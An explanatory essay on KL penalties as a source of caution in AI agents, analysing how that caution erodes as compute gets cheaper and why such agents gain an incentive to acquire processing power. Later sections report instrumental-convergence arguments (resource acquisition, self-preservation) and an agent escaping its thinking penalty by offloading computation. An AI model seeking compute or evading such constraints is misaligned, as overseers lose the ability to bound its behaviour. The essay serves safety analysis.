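# Does caution that comes from the cost of thinking wear off as AI agents gain compute?

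## The KL penalty and its two readings

A KL penalty lowers an agent's score according to how much its behaviour differs from its default. The difference is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. The penalty is used in economics, neuroscience, control engineering and the training of language models, where developers use it to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. An agent under this penalty still pursues what it values, but it is cautious in the sense that it gives up some of that value to stay close to its default behaviour.

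Researchers justify the penalty in two main ways. Some treat it as the cost of thinking, because working out a better action takes time, memory and energy, and an agent short of these stays near its habits. Others treat it as protection against error, since the agent's picture of the world, or of what counts as good, may be wrong. An agent that stays near its habits only to save effort should depart from them as it gains computing power, but more computing power does not by itself correct a wrong goal.

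### Policies, utility and nats

A policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action the agent could take. The default policy, written p0, is the policy the agent has before it deliberates. Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, call it the "initial default policy"; others call it the "prior", "reference" or "base" policy. A person's default policy might be habit, while a language model's is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards.

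Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If utility were money, an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 would have an expected utility of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets out the standard theory, in which a perfectly rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, and the effort of finding that option is not counted.

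The KL divergence of a new policy p from the default is

KL(p‖p0) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p0(x)]

The KL divergence is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an action's new probability to its default one, averaged over all actions using the new probabilities. It is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) and is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes an observer who wonders whether the agent is following the new policy or the default. The divergence is the amount of evidence for the new policy that this observer can expect to gain by watching. *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing* (2020) treats the same quantity as a planning cost, the least information needed to express a new plan in terms of an old one.

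Unlike a simple difference between probabilities, KL penalizes the same increase more heavily when the action is rare under the default. Raising an action's probability from 0.4 to 0.899 gives a divergence of about 0.55 nats, if the remaining actions shrink in proportion. Raising one from 0.001 to 0.5, a shift of the same size, gives about 2.76. Cohen and his co-authors regard KL as the safety-minded choice of distance because an outcome that is very unlikely under the default stays very unlikely as long as the divergence is small. If an action has probability zero under the default, giving it any probability at all makes the divergence infinite. *Modelling bounded rational decision-making through Wasserstein constraints* (2025) lists this as a limitation of KL, along with the fact that KL ignores how similar two actions are.

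### The objective and its solution

The agent chooses the policy p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) KL(p‖p0)

U(x) is the utility of action x. The number β goes by the name of inverse temperature, borrowed from statistical physics, and it sets the exchange rate: each nat of departure from the default costs the agent 1/β units of utility. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, give the solution:

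p(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x) exp(βU(x))

So the agent starts from its default probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with utility, and divides by Z to make the results sum to one. A short rearrangement shows why no other policy does better. Write p* for the solution. It follows from the formula that U(x) = (1/β)(ln[p*(x)/p0(x)] + ln Z), and putting this into the objective turns it into

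(1/β) ln Z − (1/β) KL(p‖p*)

The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best policy. The remaining term, (1/β) ln Z, is the net value, meaning expected utility minus the penalty, at p*. Physicists call this quantity free energy (up to a sign), and economists call it a certainty equivalent, the sure payoff that the agent would accept in place of the whole decision.

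At β = 0 the penalty per nat is infinite, so the agent follows its default, and its net value is the default's expected utility. As β grows without limit, the penalty per nat falls to zero and the agent becomes a maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest utility, provided the default gives that action any probability. Doubling every utility has exactly the same effect on behaviour as doubling β, so a value of β means little until one knows what a unit of utility is worth.

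### Three actions, one of them a trap

Take an agent with three possible actions.

| Action | Default probability | Apparent utility | True utility | Cost of always choosing it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Good | 0.099 | 1 | 1 | 2.31 |
| Extreme | 0.001 | 2 | −50 | 6.91 |

The agent chooses using only the apparent utilities. It might be a trading program whose ordinary action is to do nothing and whose good action is a sound trade. The extreme action is a trade that looks twice as profitable because the program's utility function leaves out the market crash that would follow. Under the default policy, the true expected utility is 0.099 − 0.050 = 0.049. A maximiser takes the extreme action, expecting a utility of 2 but getting −50. As β rises and moves the agent from the default policy towards maximising, the agent first favours the good action and then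 the extreme one.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this problem extremal Goodhart. A proxy tracks the real goal well enough over the range of typical actions, but strong optimisation pushes the agent outside that range, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. The problem is hard to foresee because it may not appear under weak optimisation.

Caution here means only closeness to the default policy, so an agent whose default is to drive at 200 km/h counts as cautious when it drives at 200 km/h. The protection is only as good as the default. In the example, if the default probability of the extreme action rose from 0.001 to 0.002 and that of the ordinary action fell by the same amount, the default itself would lose on average.

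The default policy may also be only an approximation of a safe policy. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate a careful person who would never take the extreme action. With limited data, the imitator cannot rule the action out and gives it a probability of 0.001. If the imitator is the default, an agent that copies it exactly has zero KL divergence from the default but infinite divergence from the person. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that an agent and a trusted person can both be close to an imitator in KL terms while the agent is infinitely far from the person. They add that a capable agent can exploit the imitator's remaining uncertainty. Their result counts against using a default built to predict a trusted policy, but not against staying near a policy that really is safe.

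A related design replaces the penalty with a cut-off. A quantilizer picks an action at random from the top fraction q of its default policy, ranked by utility. In the example, the good and extreme actions make up the top tenth, so with q = 0.1 the quantilizer takes the extreme action 1 time in 100, ten times as often as the default policy would. Expected harm can also increase at most tenfold at that value of q, according to *New paper* (2015), a summary of Jessica Taylor's original proposal by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI warns that the method depends strongly on how the default distribution is specified, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

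### The penalty as a cost of thinking

In 1967 L. J. Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, pointed out that the theory absurdly requires a person betting on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could allow for "the cost of thinking" and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox. The cost reading of the KL penalty is one such attempt. On this reading, deliberation uses resources to change the agent's probabilities from p0 to p, and the KL term measures how much it uses. Ortega (2024), in *Why does every choice come with an entropy tax?*, likens the KL term to a tax on every decision. Ortega and Braun accordingly call β the "resource parameter". An agent with β near zero has almost no resources and acts from habit, while an agent with a very large β has enough to find the best action.

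*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) derives a cost of thinking in nats, rather than seconds, from a simple search in which the agent draws candidates at random until one falls in a target set. If the target has probability P, the search takes 1/P draws on average. The paper requires the cost to depend continuously on P alone, to add up when the agent narrows the target in stages, and to be higher for rarer targets. Only a multiple of the logarithm meets all three conditions, so the cost is proportional to the log of the expected number of draws. The derivation is sound, but the resulting cost is stylised. In the example, hitting the extreme action takes 1,000 draws on average and hitting the good one about 10, a ratio of roughly 99 to 1, while the costs in nats differ by a factor of three. If the cost is instead proportional to the number of draws,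 it rises much faster as targets get rarer than the formula implies. The paper leaves the link to ordinary measures of computation, such as running time and memory, for future work.

If the agent weighed the cost of thinking before each decision, that weighing would be a decision with its own cost, and so on without end. Ortega and colleagues avoid this regress by denying that the agent reasons about the cost at all. It tries to maximise utility alone until something interrupts it. To an outside observer, the result looks like a deliberate compromise between utility and effort, but the agent has no preference for its default and stays close to it because it runs out of resources.

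### The penalty as protection against error

On the robustness reading, the penalty would make sense even if thinking used no resources. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) proves that maximising the objective above is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent, who can lower the payoff of any action but incurs a penalty of its own for doing so. The opponent does best by most reducing the payoffs of the actions that the agent has raised furthest above their default probabilities. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends this to reinforcement learning, where the opponent stands for possible errors in the reward function, and suggests that an agent may turn its uncertainty about the reward into a penalty. 1/β then expresses how much error the agent guards against.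 The trading program would hold back from the extreme trade because the figure of 2 might be wrong, and a faster machine would not remove that reason.

### What sets β

The two readings share one objective and one solution. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) lists bounded rationality, rational inattention (an economic theory of limited attention), control engineering and robustness among the fields that have studied that objective. Given the same p0, utilities and β, an agent that is saving effort and an agent that is guarding against error choose each action with the same probability, so their choices at that one setting can't distinguish them. The readings differ on what determines β. If β reflects how scarce computation is, then more compute raises it and caution wears off. If it reflects distrust of the model or the goal, it should change only when that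 distrust does. An experiment could test this by varying the compute, with the default and the uncertainty held fixed, and checking whether the agent's choices change.

An agent can have both of these motives. Ortega and Braun (2011) split a decision into two steps, the agent's action and then the environment's response, and give each step its own parameter. In one case they derive, the agent has unlimited resources for choosing its action but still assumes the worst about the environment. So an agent can be extremely wary even with unlimited computation, but its wariness takes a different form. It chooses the action with the best worst-case outcome and has no tendency to stay near its default.

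### Three senses of "more capable"

Claims that a more capable agent will be less cautious conflate several changes that the theory treats differently. In the simplest, the penalty per nat of deliberation falls, so β rises, while the default stays the same.

A larger budget is a different change, because here the agent faces no penalty per nat but cannot exceed a cap of K nats. This is the other form of the problem in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016). For any cap that binds, some value of β yields the same policy, so we cannot tell the two forms apart from the policy at one level of stakes. But if all the utilities double, an agent with a per-nat penalty moves further from its default, because each nat now yields more utility for the same penalty, while an agent with a fixed cap keeps the same policy. In the example,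 6.91 nats are enough to take the extreme action every time, so raising the cap beyond that changes nothing.

Training can also give the agent a better default by changing p0 itself. Suppose it raises the default probability of the good action from 0.099 to 0.9. Choosing that action every time now incurs a KL penalty of 0.11 nats, down from 2.31, so the agent does better while departing less from its default. Ortega and colleagues count this among the advantages of a good prior, since an agent that already knows the best action doesn't need to inspect any other. But the KL penalty would be just as low if training had rewarded apparent utility and raised the probability of the *extreme* action to 0.9. That agent could follow its default exactly, incur no penalty, and lose about 45 units of true utility per decision.

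## How far an agent moves when thinking gets cheaper

On the cost reading, β rises as thinking gets cheaper. A higher β usually moves the agent further from its default and never moves it closer. How fast the agent moves depends on whether it uses compute for each nat of change in its policy or for each candidate action it examines. The same improvement in computing has very different effects in the two cases.

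### Why distance never shrinks as β rises

Suppose the price of a nat falls from a to b. Let the agent's best policy at price a have expected utility U_a and divergence K_a from the default, and let its best policy at price b have U_b and K_b. Each policy is the best one at its own price, so

U_a − aK_a ≥ U_b − aK_b

U_b − bK_b ≥ U_a − bK_a

Adding the two lines and cancelling the utilities leaves (a − b)(K_b − K_a) ≥ 0. Since a is larger than b, K_b is at least as large as K_a. Economists use the same argument to show that a firm never buys less of an input because its price has fallen. The argument doesn't depend on the formula for KL, so it holds for any measure of distance from the default.

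The KL formula also gives the speed. Write Ū for the average utility under the agent's current policy. Differentiating p(x) = p0(x) exp(βU(x)) / Z with respect to β gives

dp(x)/dβ = p(x) [U(x) − Ū]

So an action gains probability while its utility is above the current average and loses probability once the average has overtaken it. Multiplying this line by U(x) and summing over actions shows that Ū itself grows at a rate equal to the variance of utility under the current policy. At the best policy, the divergence is βŪ − ln Z. The derivative of ln Z is Ū, which cancels, and what remains is

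dKL/dβ = β Var(U)

A variance is never negative, so the divergence never falls as β rises. Its slope is zero only at β = 0, or when all the actions the agent might take are equally good. Near the default, the divergence grows slowly, roughly as β²/2 times the variance under the default policy, so doubling β makes it about four times as large for an agent that has barely begun to deliberate. As the agent approaches a maximiser, the divergence approaches a ceiling of −ln p0 of its best action, which is 6.91 nats in the running example.

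| β | Good action | Extreme action | KL (nats) | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| 4 | 58% | 32% | 2.67 | −15.5 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 99.6% | 6.86 | −49.8 |

No value of β makes this agent reliably take the good action. The good action's probability peaks at 62%, near β = 3.4, where the extreme action's probability is already 19%. The two are equally likely at β = 4.6. The agent moves fastest at about that point, because it splits its choices between actions with different utilities, which makes the variance in utility high. Between β = 0 and β = 1 it moves only 0.08 nats, so someone who watched only that range might conclude that β hardly matters.

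### A price for each nat

The objective penalizes every nat equally. To explain why a penalty on thinking should take this form, Ortega and Braun (2012) start from a physical example, a single gas molecule in a box at constant temperature. A piston pushes the molecule, which could at first be anywhere in the box, into a fraction p of the volume. This takes work equal to kT ln(1/p), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Halving the molecule's space takes the same work each time, so the energy is proportional to the information gained about where the molecule is.

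Other devices follow the same rule but use more energy per nat. A coin set to heads, a closed door and a train facing north can each store one bit, and Ortega and Braun give each its own conversion factor between information and energy, lowest for the molecule and highest for the train. The total energy is the number of nats, which depends on the probabilities, times the device's energy per nat. If a device uses γ joules per nat and the agent values a joule at m units of utility, then the penalty per nat is γm and β = 1/(γm). A device that uses a tenth of the energy per nat therefore gives the agent ten times the β. In the example, raising β from 1 to 10 raises the chance of the extreme action from 0.6% to 99.6%.

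Physics sets a minimum on the energy that thinking uses. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, or 4 × 10⁻²¹ per nat. So β cannot rise forever while the temperature and the value of energy stay the same. But the minimum is far too low to keep an agent cautious, because a move of 6.86 nats would then take only about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

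The weak point of this account is its assumption that every nat takes equal effort. KL compares the policy before and after deliberation but does not measure the work in between. An agent might, for example, have to factor a number to learn which of two doors hides a prize. If it starts with no preference between the doors, finding the answer moves it by ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the number has ten digits or a thousand. A chip that is ten times as efficient cuts the effort per nat tenfold on any given problem, but that effort still varies enormously between problems, so an agent with a single machine would have many values of β.

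### Searching by repeated draws

β can be translated into the average number of actions an agent must draw in a search before it accepts one. Ortega and colleagues give a search procedure that produces exactly the policy for a chosen β. The agent draws an action x from its default and accepts it with probability exp(β[U(x) − U_max]), where U_max is the highest utility available. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The agent always accepts the best action, and it accepts the others less often as β rises. On average it needs exp(βU_max)/Z draws to accept an action. In the example, that is 1 draw at β = 0, 6 at β = 1, 321 at β = 4 and 996 at β = 10.

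These numbers are a thousand times the extreme action's probabilities in the table above. The agent accepts the extreme action whenever it comes up, so the chance of ending with it is the 0.001 chance per draw multiplied by the average number of draws. An agent that makes twice as many draws on average is twice as likely to end with the extreme action. The draws can run in parallel, so an agent with more processors can reach a higher β without taking longer to decide.

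Ortega and colleagues base their cost formula on the logarithm of the average number of draws, which is an upper limit on the divergence. The divergence is βŪ − ln Z, the log of the draws is βU_max − ln Z, and the average utility Ū cannot exceed the maximum, U_max. But the divergence can be far below this limit. At β = 4 the agent has moved 2.67 nats, while the log of its 321 draws is 5.77. Estimating effort from the change in the policy alone would give about 14 draws.

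How much a longer search raises β depends on the utilities of the available options. Ortega and colleagues simulated an agent with a million options whose utilities ran smoothly from 0 to 1, and the number of options it inspected grew roughly in proportion to β. In the three-action example, a gap in utility separates the best action from the other two, and going from 6 draws to 321 only quadruples β.

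Language-model developers often use a simpler procedure, best-of-n, in which the system draws n candidates from the default and takes the one with the highest score. To find how far this moves the policy, give every possible candidate a rank between 0 and 1 according to its utility. A single draw from the default is then equally likely to have any rank. All n draws fall below rank t with probability tⁿ, so the rank of the winner has density ntⁿ⁻¹, where a single draw has density 1. The divergence between the two is

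∫₀¹ ntⁿ⁻¹ ln(ntⁿ⁻¹) dt = ln n − (n−1)/n

The logarithm inside the integral splits into ln n and (n−1) ln t. The average of ln t over the winner's ranks is −1/n, which gives the formula's second term. When several ranks belong to the same action, combining them cannot increase the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

Researchers had often treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound and can be a poor one. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. The formula is close when the n draws rarely repeat an answer, but much too high when n is large enough that the best answer comes up many times. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language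 Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently and compares an agent that has a budget of Δ nats with the best of e^Δ draws.

| Draws (n) | Good action | Extreme action | KL (nats) | Upper bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 64% | 1.0% | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 90% | 9.5% | 2.44 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 4.56 | 5.91 |

Ten times as many draws adds about 2.3 nats to the bound, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Each further nat requires multiplying the number of draws by at least 2.7. The objective with a constant penalty per nat leaves out this growth in the number of draws. A fall in the price of computing therefore moves an agent that searches by best-of-n less far from its default than that objective would suggest.

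A short search even helps this agent. The best of ten draws has a true expected utility of 0.14, compared with 0.05 for the default. By a hundred draws, the trap dominates and expected utility falls to −3.9. Best-of-n depends only on how the candidates rank, so it picks the good action whenever that action is drawn and the extreme one is not. The accept-or-reject procedure that averages ten draws has the same 1% risk of picking the extreme action, but it picks the good action only 28% of the time because it often rejects it and continues searching for a better one.

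### Deciding when to stop

In best-of-n, someone has to choose n, but an agent that pays for each draw can decide for itself when to stop. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a blog post about agents whose thinking is part of the world they act on, illustrates this with a slot machine that sells tickets. Each ticket costs a fixed amount c and shows a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The player can buy any number of tickets and then cash in the highest.

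Suppose the player's best ticket so far is m. The next ticket beats it with probability 1 − m, and when it does, it wins by (1 − m)/2 on average. Buying one more ticket is therefore worth (1 − m)²/2, and the player should stop as soon as that is no more than c, which happens when

m ≥ 1 − √(2c)

The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* derives the same threshold for someone selling a house who pays c to attract each offer. The threshold holds for c up to 1/2 and is the same whether or not the seller can go back to an earlier offer. It doesn't change from one offer to the next, so a seller who has turned down an offer has no reason to return to it.

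A player who follows this rule is a quantilizer, because the ticket they cash in is equally likely to be any number above the threshold and is therefore a random draw from the top fraction q = √(2c) of the default. At c = 0.02, the player buys tickets until one exceeds 0.8, so q is 0.2 and the search takes five tickets on average. If tickets become 100 times cheaper, the threshold rises to 0.98, q falls to 0.02, and the search takes fifty tickets on average, though the player spends only a tenth as much in total. Making thinking 100 times cheaper thus makes q ten times smaller and the quantilizer's limit on expected harm ten times looser.

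Beirami and colleagues analyse the general form of this rule, in which a system keeps drawing until a candidate clears a threshold. They show that if each draw has a chance q of clearing it, the divergence from the default is ln(1/q), which is also the log of the expected number of draws. For this kind of search, the cost formula of Ortega and colleagues and the KL divergence therefore agree exactly. In the slot-machine example, the divergence rises from 1.6 nats to 3.9 when tickets become 100 times cheaper. Beirami and colleagues also found that drawing to a threshold raises the reward more than best-of-n for the same compute, while best-of-n gives a better result for the same divergence. An agent short of compute therefore has reason to draw to a threshold, even though this takes it further from its default.

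The square root comes from evenly spread tickets, which have a highest possible value. If the numbers instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, they have no highest value. The expected gain from one more draw is then e^(−m), which is also the fraction of tickets above m. The player stops when this equals c, so q = c, and tickets that are 100 times cheaper make q 100 times smaller. As thinking takes less compute, an agent's caution therefore wears off faster if there is always something much better left to find.

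The trap example differs again because it has only three levels of utility, so the agent's behaviour changes at only two prices. When the best action it has drawn is the ordinary one, another draw is worth 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 2 = 0.101. When the best is the good action, another draw is worth 0.001. At any price above 0.101, the agent takes whatever it draws first, and so follows its default. Between 0.101 and 0.001, a hundredfold range, it stops at the first action that is at least good, which gives it a 1% chance of taking the extreme action. Below 0.001, it keeps drawing until it finds the extreme action, and takes it every time.

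The blog post proposes deliberately penalising an agent for thinking, so that it settles for plans that are good enough. Its author concedes that any real version would have gaps. For example, the agent might hand its computation to a machine that the penalty does not cover, and it would then think without penalty and act as a maximiser. If the chance of this is the same at every step, the agent will almost certainly escape the penalty eventually. At 1% per step, the probability that it has escaped passes one half after 69 steps. The penalty on an agent's thinking can therefore disappear even if the cost of computing does not change.

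### The falling price of running a model

Better algorithms allow a longer search on the same budget. The closest available measure of this is the price of running trained AI models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering, and found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the study looked only at models that anyone can download and run, which reduces the effect of competition between sellers, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining improvement was about 3 times a year. Hardware gains add to this, with *From AGI to ASI* (2026) putting the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year over six decades.

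A more recent figure from *Data Insights*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, points the same way. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of computing capacity therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work by agents as it had a year earlier, though the figure does not break this gain down by cause. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* lists several reasons why running a model gets cheaper. Developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, more efficient methods reduce the cost of each word or word fragment a model produces, and newer models often reach the same result in fewer steps.

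Estimates for training are much less certain. The computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 10 each year, according to a guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80% range from 2 to 50 and reports published estimates from 1.1 to 300. It is also unclear whether a developer with a fixed budget would get these gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured improvement comes from methods that help more at larger scale. In its experiments, a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms may therefore come from larger budgets.

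If the cost of running a model falls by a factor of 3 each year, we can calculate the chance that the agent in the trap example takes the extreme action. The table shows this chance for three agents. The first starts at β = 1 with a penalty on each nat, the second has a fixed budget that initially lets it take the best of 6 draws, and the third starts with a penalty of 0.05 units of utility per draw.

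| Year | Price per nat | Fixed budget, best-of-n | Price per draw, free to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1% |
| 1 | 12% | 1.8% | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 5.3% | 1% |
| 3 | 100% | 15% | 1% |
| 4 | 100% | 39% | 100% |

The agent penalized per nat loses its caution within two years, and the agent with a fixed budget loses it gradually. The agent penalized per draw takes the same risk for three years and then falls into the trap every time, so its behavior up to year 3 would be no evidence about its behavior in year 4.

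The dates come from an invented example, and a rarer trap would delay the agent with a fixed budget, which uses best-of-n, much more than the agent with a constant penalty per nat. If the default probability of the extreme action were one in a million, the best-of-n agent would need a thousand times as many draws to run the same risk, which would take a little over six more years at this rate. For the other agent, the extreme action would overtake the good one at β = 11.5 instead of 4.6, a delay of less than a year. The size of this difference depends on how isolated the trap is. In the slot-machine example, where slightly better tickets are always available, cutting the penalty per nat to a third and tripling the number of draws in best-of-n each move the agent about 1.1 nats further once it is well away from its default.

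### When the default moves too

So far we have treated the default as fixed, but an agent's default changes as it learns. A person who works out a better route to the office soon takes it without thinking. Once an agent forms a new habit this way, the KL penalty measures distance from that habit.

If the agent in the example keeps β at 1, thinking never gets easier, but the agent can still adopt each policy it chooses as the default for the next round. Each round multiplies an action's probability by exp(U(x)) and rescales, so ten rounds multiply the original probability by exp(10U(x)), up to rescaling. The resulting policy is exactly the one an agent with β = 10 would choose in one step from the original default. It takes the extreme action 99.6% of the time and is 6.86 nats from that default.

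The total penalty is small for how far the agent moves. The largest single move is 0.19 nats, in the fourth round, and all ten moves add up to only 0.94. KL divergences don't add along a path the way distances do, so many short steps can incur a small total penalty and still end far from the start. At β = 1, an agent that made the whole move at once would incur a penalty of 6.86 units of utility for a gain in apparent utility of about 1.9, so it would never make that move.

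Something similar can happen when developers train a model on its own search results. Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2, a language model from Meta, learned from outputs that best-of-n had selected. Other researchers have since built methods that train a model to reproduce best-of-n's choices in a single draw. Some developers also reset the reference model during training, which moves the point from which the penalty measures distance. If the model searches again after such a step, it starts further from the original model.

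This drift is harmless if the agent's utilities are right, because its habits then improve. In the example, the drift would also stop if the agent noticed its losses and corrected its utility function, but the KL penalty doesn't prompt it to do so. By the tenth round the agent moves only 0.003 nats from its current default, so by that measure it is more cautious than in any earlier round.

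## Why an agent that pays to think would want more processing power

An agent that loses some of what it values whenever it thinks has a reason to reduce that loss, for example by acquiring faster processors or more of them. On the cost reading, we can work out how much the new processors are worth to the agent, which depends on how much it already thinks and how many decisions it has ahead.

### What a cheaper nat is worth

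The net value at a given β is

V(β) = (1/β) ln Σ p0(x) exp(βU(x)) = (1/β) ln Z

To see how it changes with β, differentiate the two factors in turn. The derivative of 1/β is −1/β², and the derivative of ln Z is the average utility Ū, so

dV/dβ = Ū/β − (ln Z)/β² = (βŪ − ln Z)/β²

The expression in brackets is the divergence of the best policy from the default, which leaves

dV/dβ = KL/β²

A divergence is never negative, so raising β never lowers the value the agent places on the decision. Ortega and colleagues plot this value rising with β and explain that an agent values a decision more when it has more control over the outcome.

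The result is easier to grasp in terms of the penalty per nat, c = 1/β, for which the same calculation gives dV/dc = −KL. An agent that moves K nats from its default gains K times any small cut in the penalty, just as a household that uses 300 kilowatt-hours a month saves €3 when the price per kilowatt-hour falls by a cent. Agents that move further from their default therefore gain more from the same cut. In the trap example, cutting c by 0.01 is worth 0.0008 to the agent at β = 1, which moves only 0.08 nats, and about 0.07 to the agent at β = 10, which moves 6.86 nats.

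| β | Apparent expected utility | KL penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.69 | 1.31 |

An agent at β = 1 would give up to 0.39 units of utility per decision to reach β = 4, and up to 1.15 to reach β = 10. Only about 0.06 of the 0.39 comes from a smaller utility penalty on the thinking it already does. The rest comes from the different policy it adopts when the penalty per nat is smaller. The agent therefore wants more processing power mainly because it could then move away from its default policy.

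These figures use the apparent utilities, since the agent can see only those. Under the true utilities, the agent loses about 15 units per decision by moving from β = 1 to β = 4, far more than it would give up to get the upgrade.

The 0.39 is also the upgrade's value for a single decision, but a processor can be used for many. The same upgrade is worth 39 to an agent that expects to make 100 similar decisions, so a long-running agent has much more reason to acquire compute than one that stops after a single task.

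Agents whose thinking is limited in other ways have a similar incentive, but its size changes differently. If the agent pays for each draw from its default, a small price cut is worth the size of the cut times the number of draws. In the trap example, the agent makes about 10 draws per decision while the price is between 0.101 and 0.001, so cutting the price from 0.002 to 0.001 is worth only 0.01 units of utility. Below 0.001 it makes 1,000 draws, so cutting the price from 0.001 to zero is worth 1 unit. An agent with a fixed cap on its nats values extra capacity less the more it has. A small increase is worth 1 unit of utility per nat at a cap of 0.08 nats, 0.25 at a cap of 2.67, and nothing beyond 6.91.

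### When more capacity is worth little

If every action is equally good, or the default already always takes the best action, the agent has no reason to leave its default. Its divergence from the default is then zero at every β, and capacity has no value to it.

A default that usually picks the good action weakens the incentive to gain compute but doesn't remove it. Suppose training raises the default probability of the good action to 0.9, lowers that of the ordinary action to 0.099 and leaves the extreme action at 0.001. The upgrade from β = 1 to β = 4 is now worth 0.05 per decision instead of 0.39. But an upgrade from β = 1 to β = 10 is still worth 0.38, because the extreme action still looks twice as good as what the agent usually does. An agent with good habits may therefore still have a strong incentive to seek a large increase in compute, even if a small one is worth little to it.

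Extra compute also helps an agent only if compute is what limits it. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) compares two chess programs. One stores the positions it has met and the most successful move from each, and the other searches through possible continuations. More computing time when choosing a move lets the second program search deeper, but it doesn't help the first, which only has to look up its move and would gain from more memory instead.

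Finally, extra processing power may not be worth the resources it uses. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for intelligence of its own. An agent that others can inspect may also do better by knowing less, for example when it wants them to trust a commitment.

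How much an agent gains from more processing power also depends on how the values it is searching through are distributed. In the ticket example, making tickets 100 times cheaper, from 0.02 to 0.0002, raises the player's net value by 0.18, and a second hundredfold cut raises it by only 0.018. If the numbers on the tickets had no upper limit and followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, each hundredfold cut would add 4.6, however many had gone before, so an agent in that position would never reach a point where it had enough processing power.

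### Older arguments for the same conclusion

AI safety researchers were already arguing that capable agents would seek computing power well before anyone connected the claim to a KL penalty. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that self-improving systems converge on one way of allocating physical and computational resources, drawn from microeconomics. He expected such systems to show drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

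Bostrom prefers the term "instrumental goals" for things an agent wants because they help with something else. He points out that "drive" suggests an inner urge, whereas most adults have good reason to fill in their tax returns but would not be described as having a drive to do so. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with almost any final goal. These include cognitive enhancement, since better reasoning tends to improve decisions, and acquiring resources.

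Bostrom also argues that an agent with modest goals could still want more computing power. An agent that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, with each check worth less than the one before but still worth something. The paperclip case assumes that the extra resources have no relevant cost to the agent. A penalty on thinking is such a cost, and with any fixed positive penalty, the agent stops once another check is worth less than the penalty for doing it. But Bostrom expects the cost of acquiring resources to keep falling as technology matures, so the agent would do more and more checks before stopping.

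A different argument concerns satisficers, agents that stop trying once their expected utility reaches a set level. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) imagines one that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine, so it stops once it is 90% sure it has built ten. Armstrong worries that a satisficer could easily hit its target by turning itself into a maximiser. His argument shows only that it may do this, because any other plan that reaches the target is just as acceptable to it. If it counts the cost of becoming a maximiser, it may prefer another plan.

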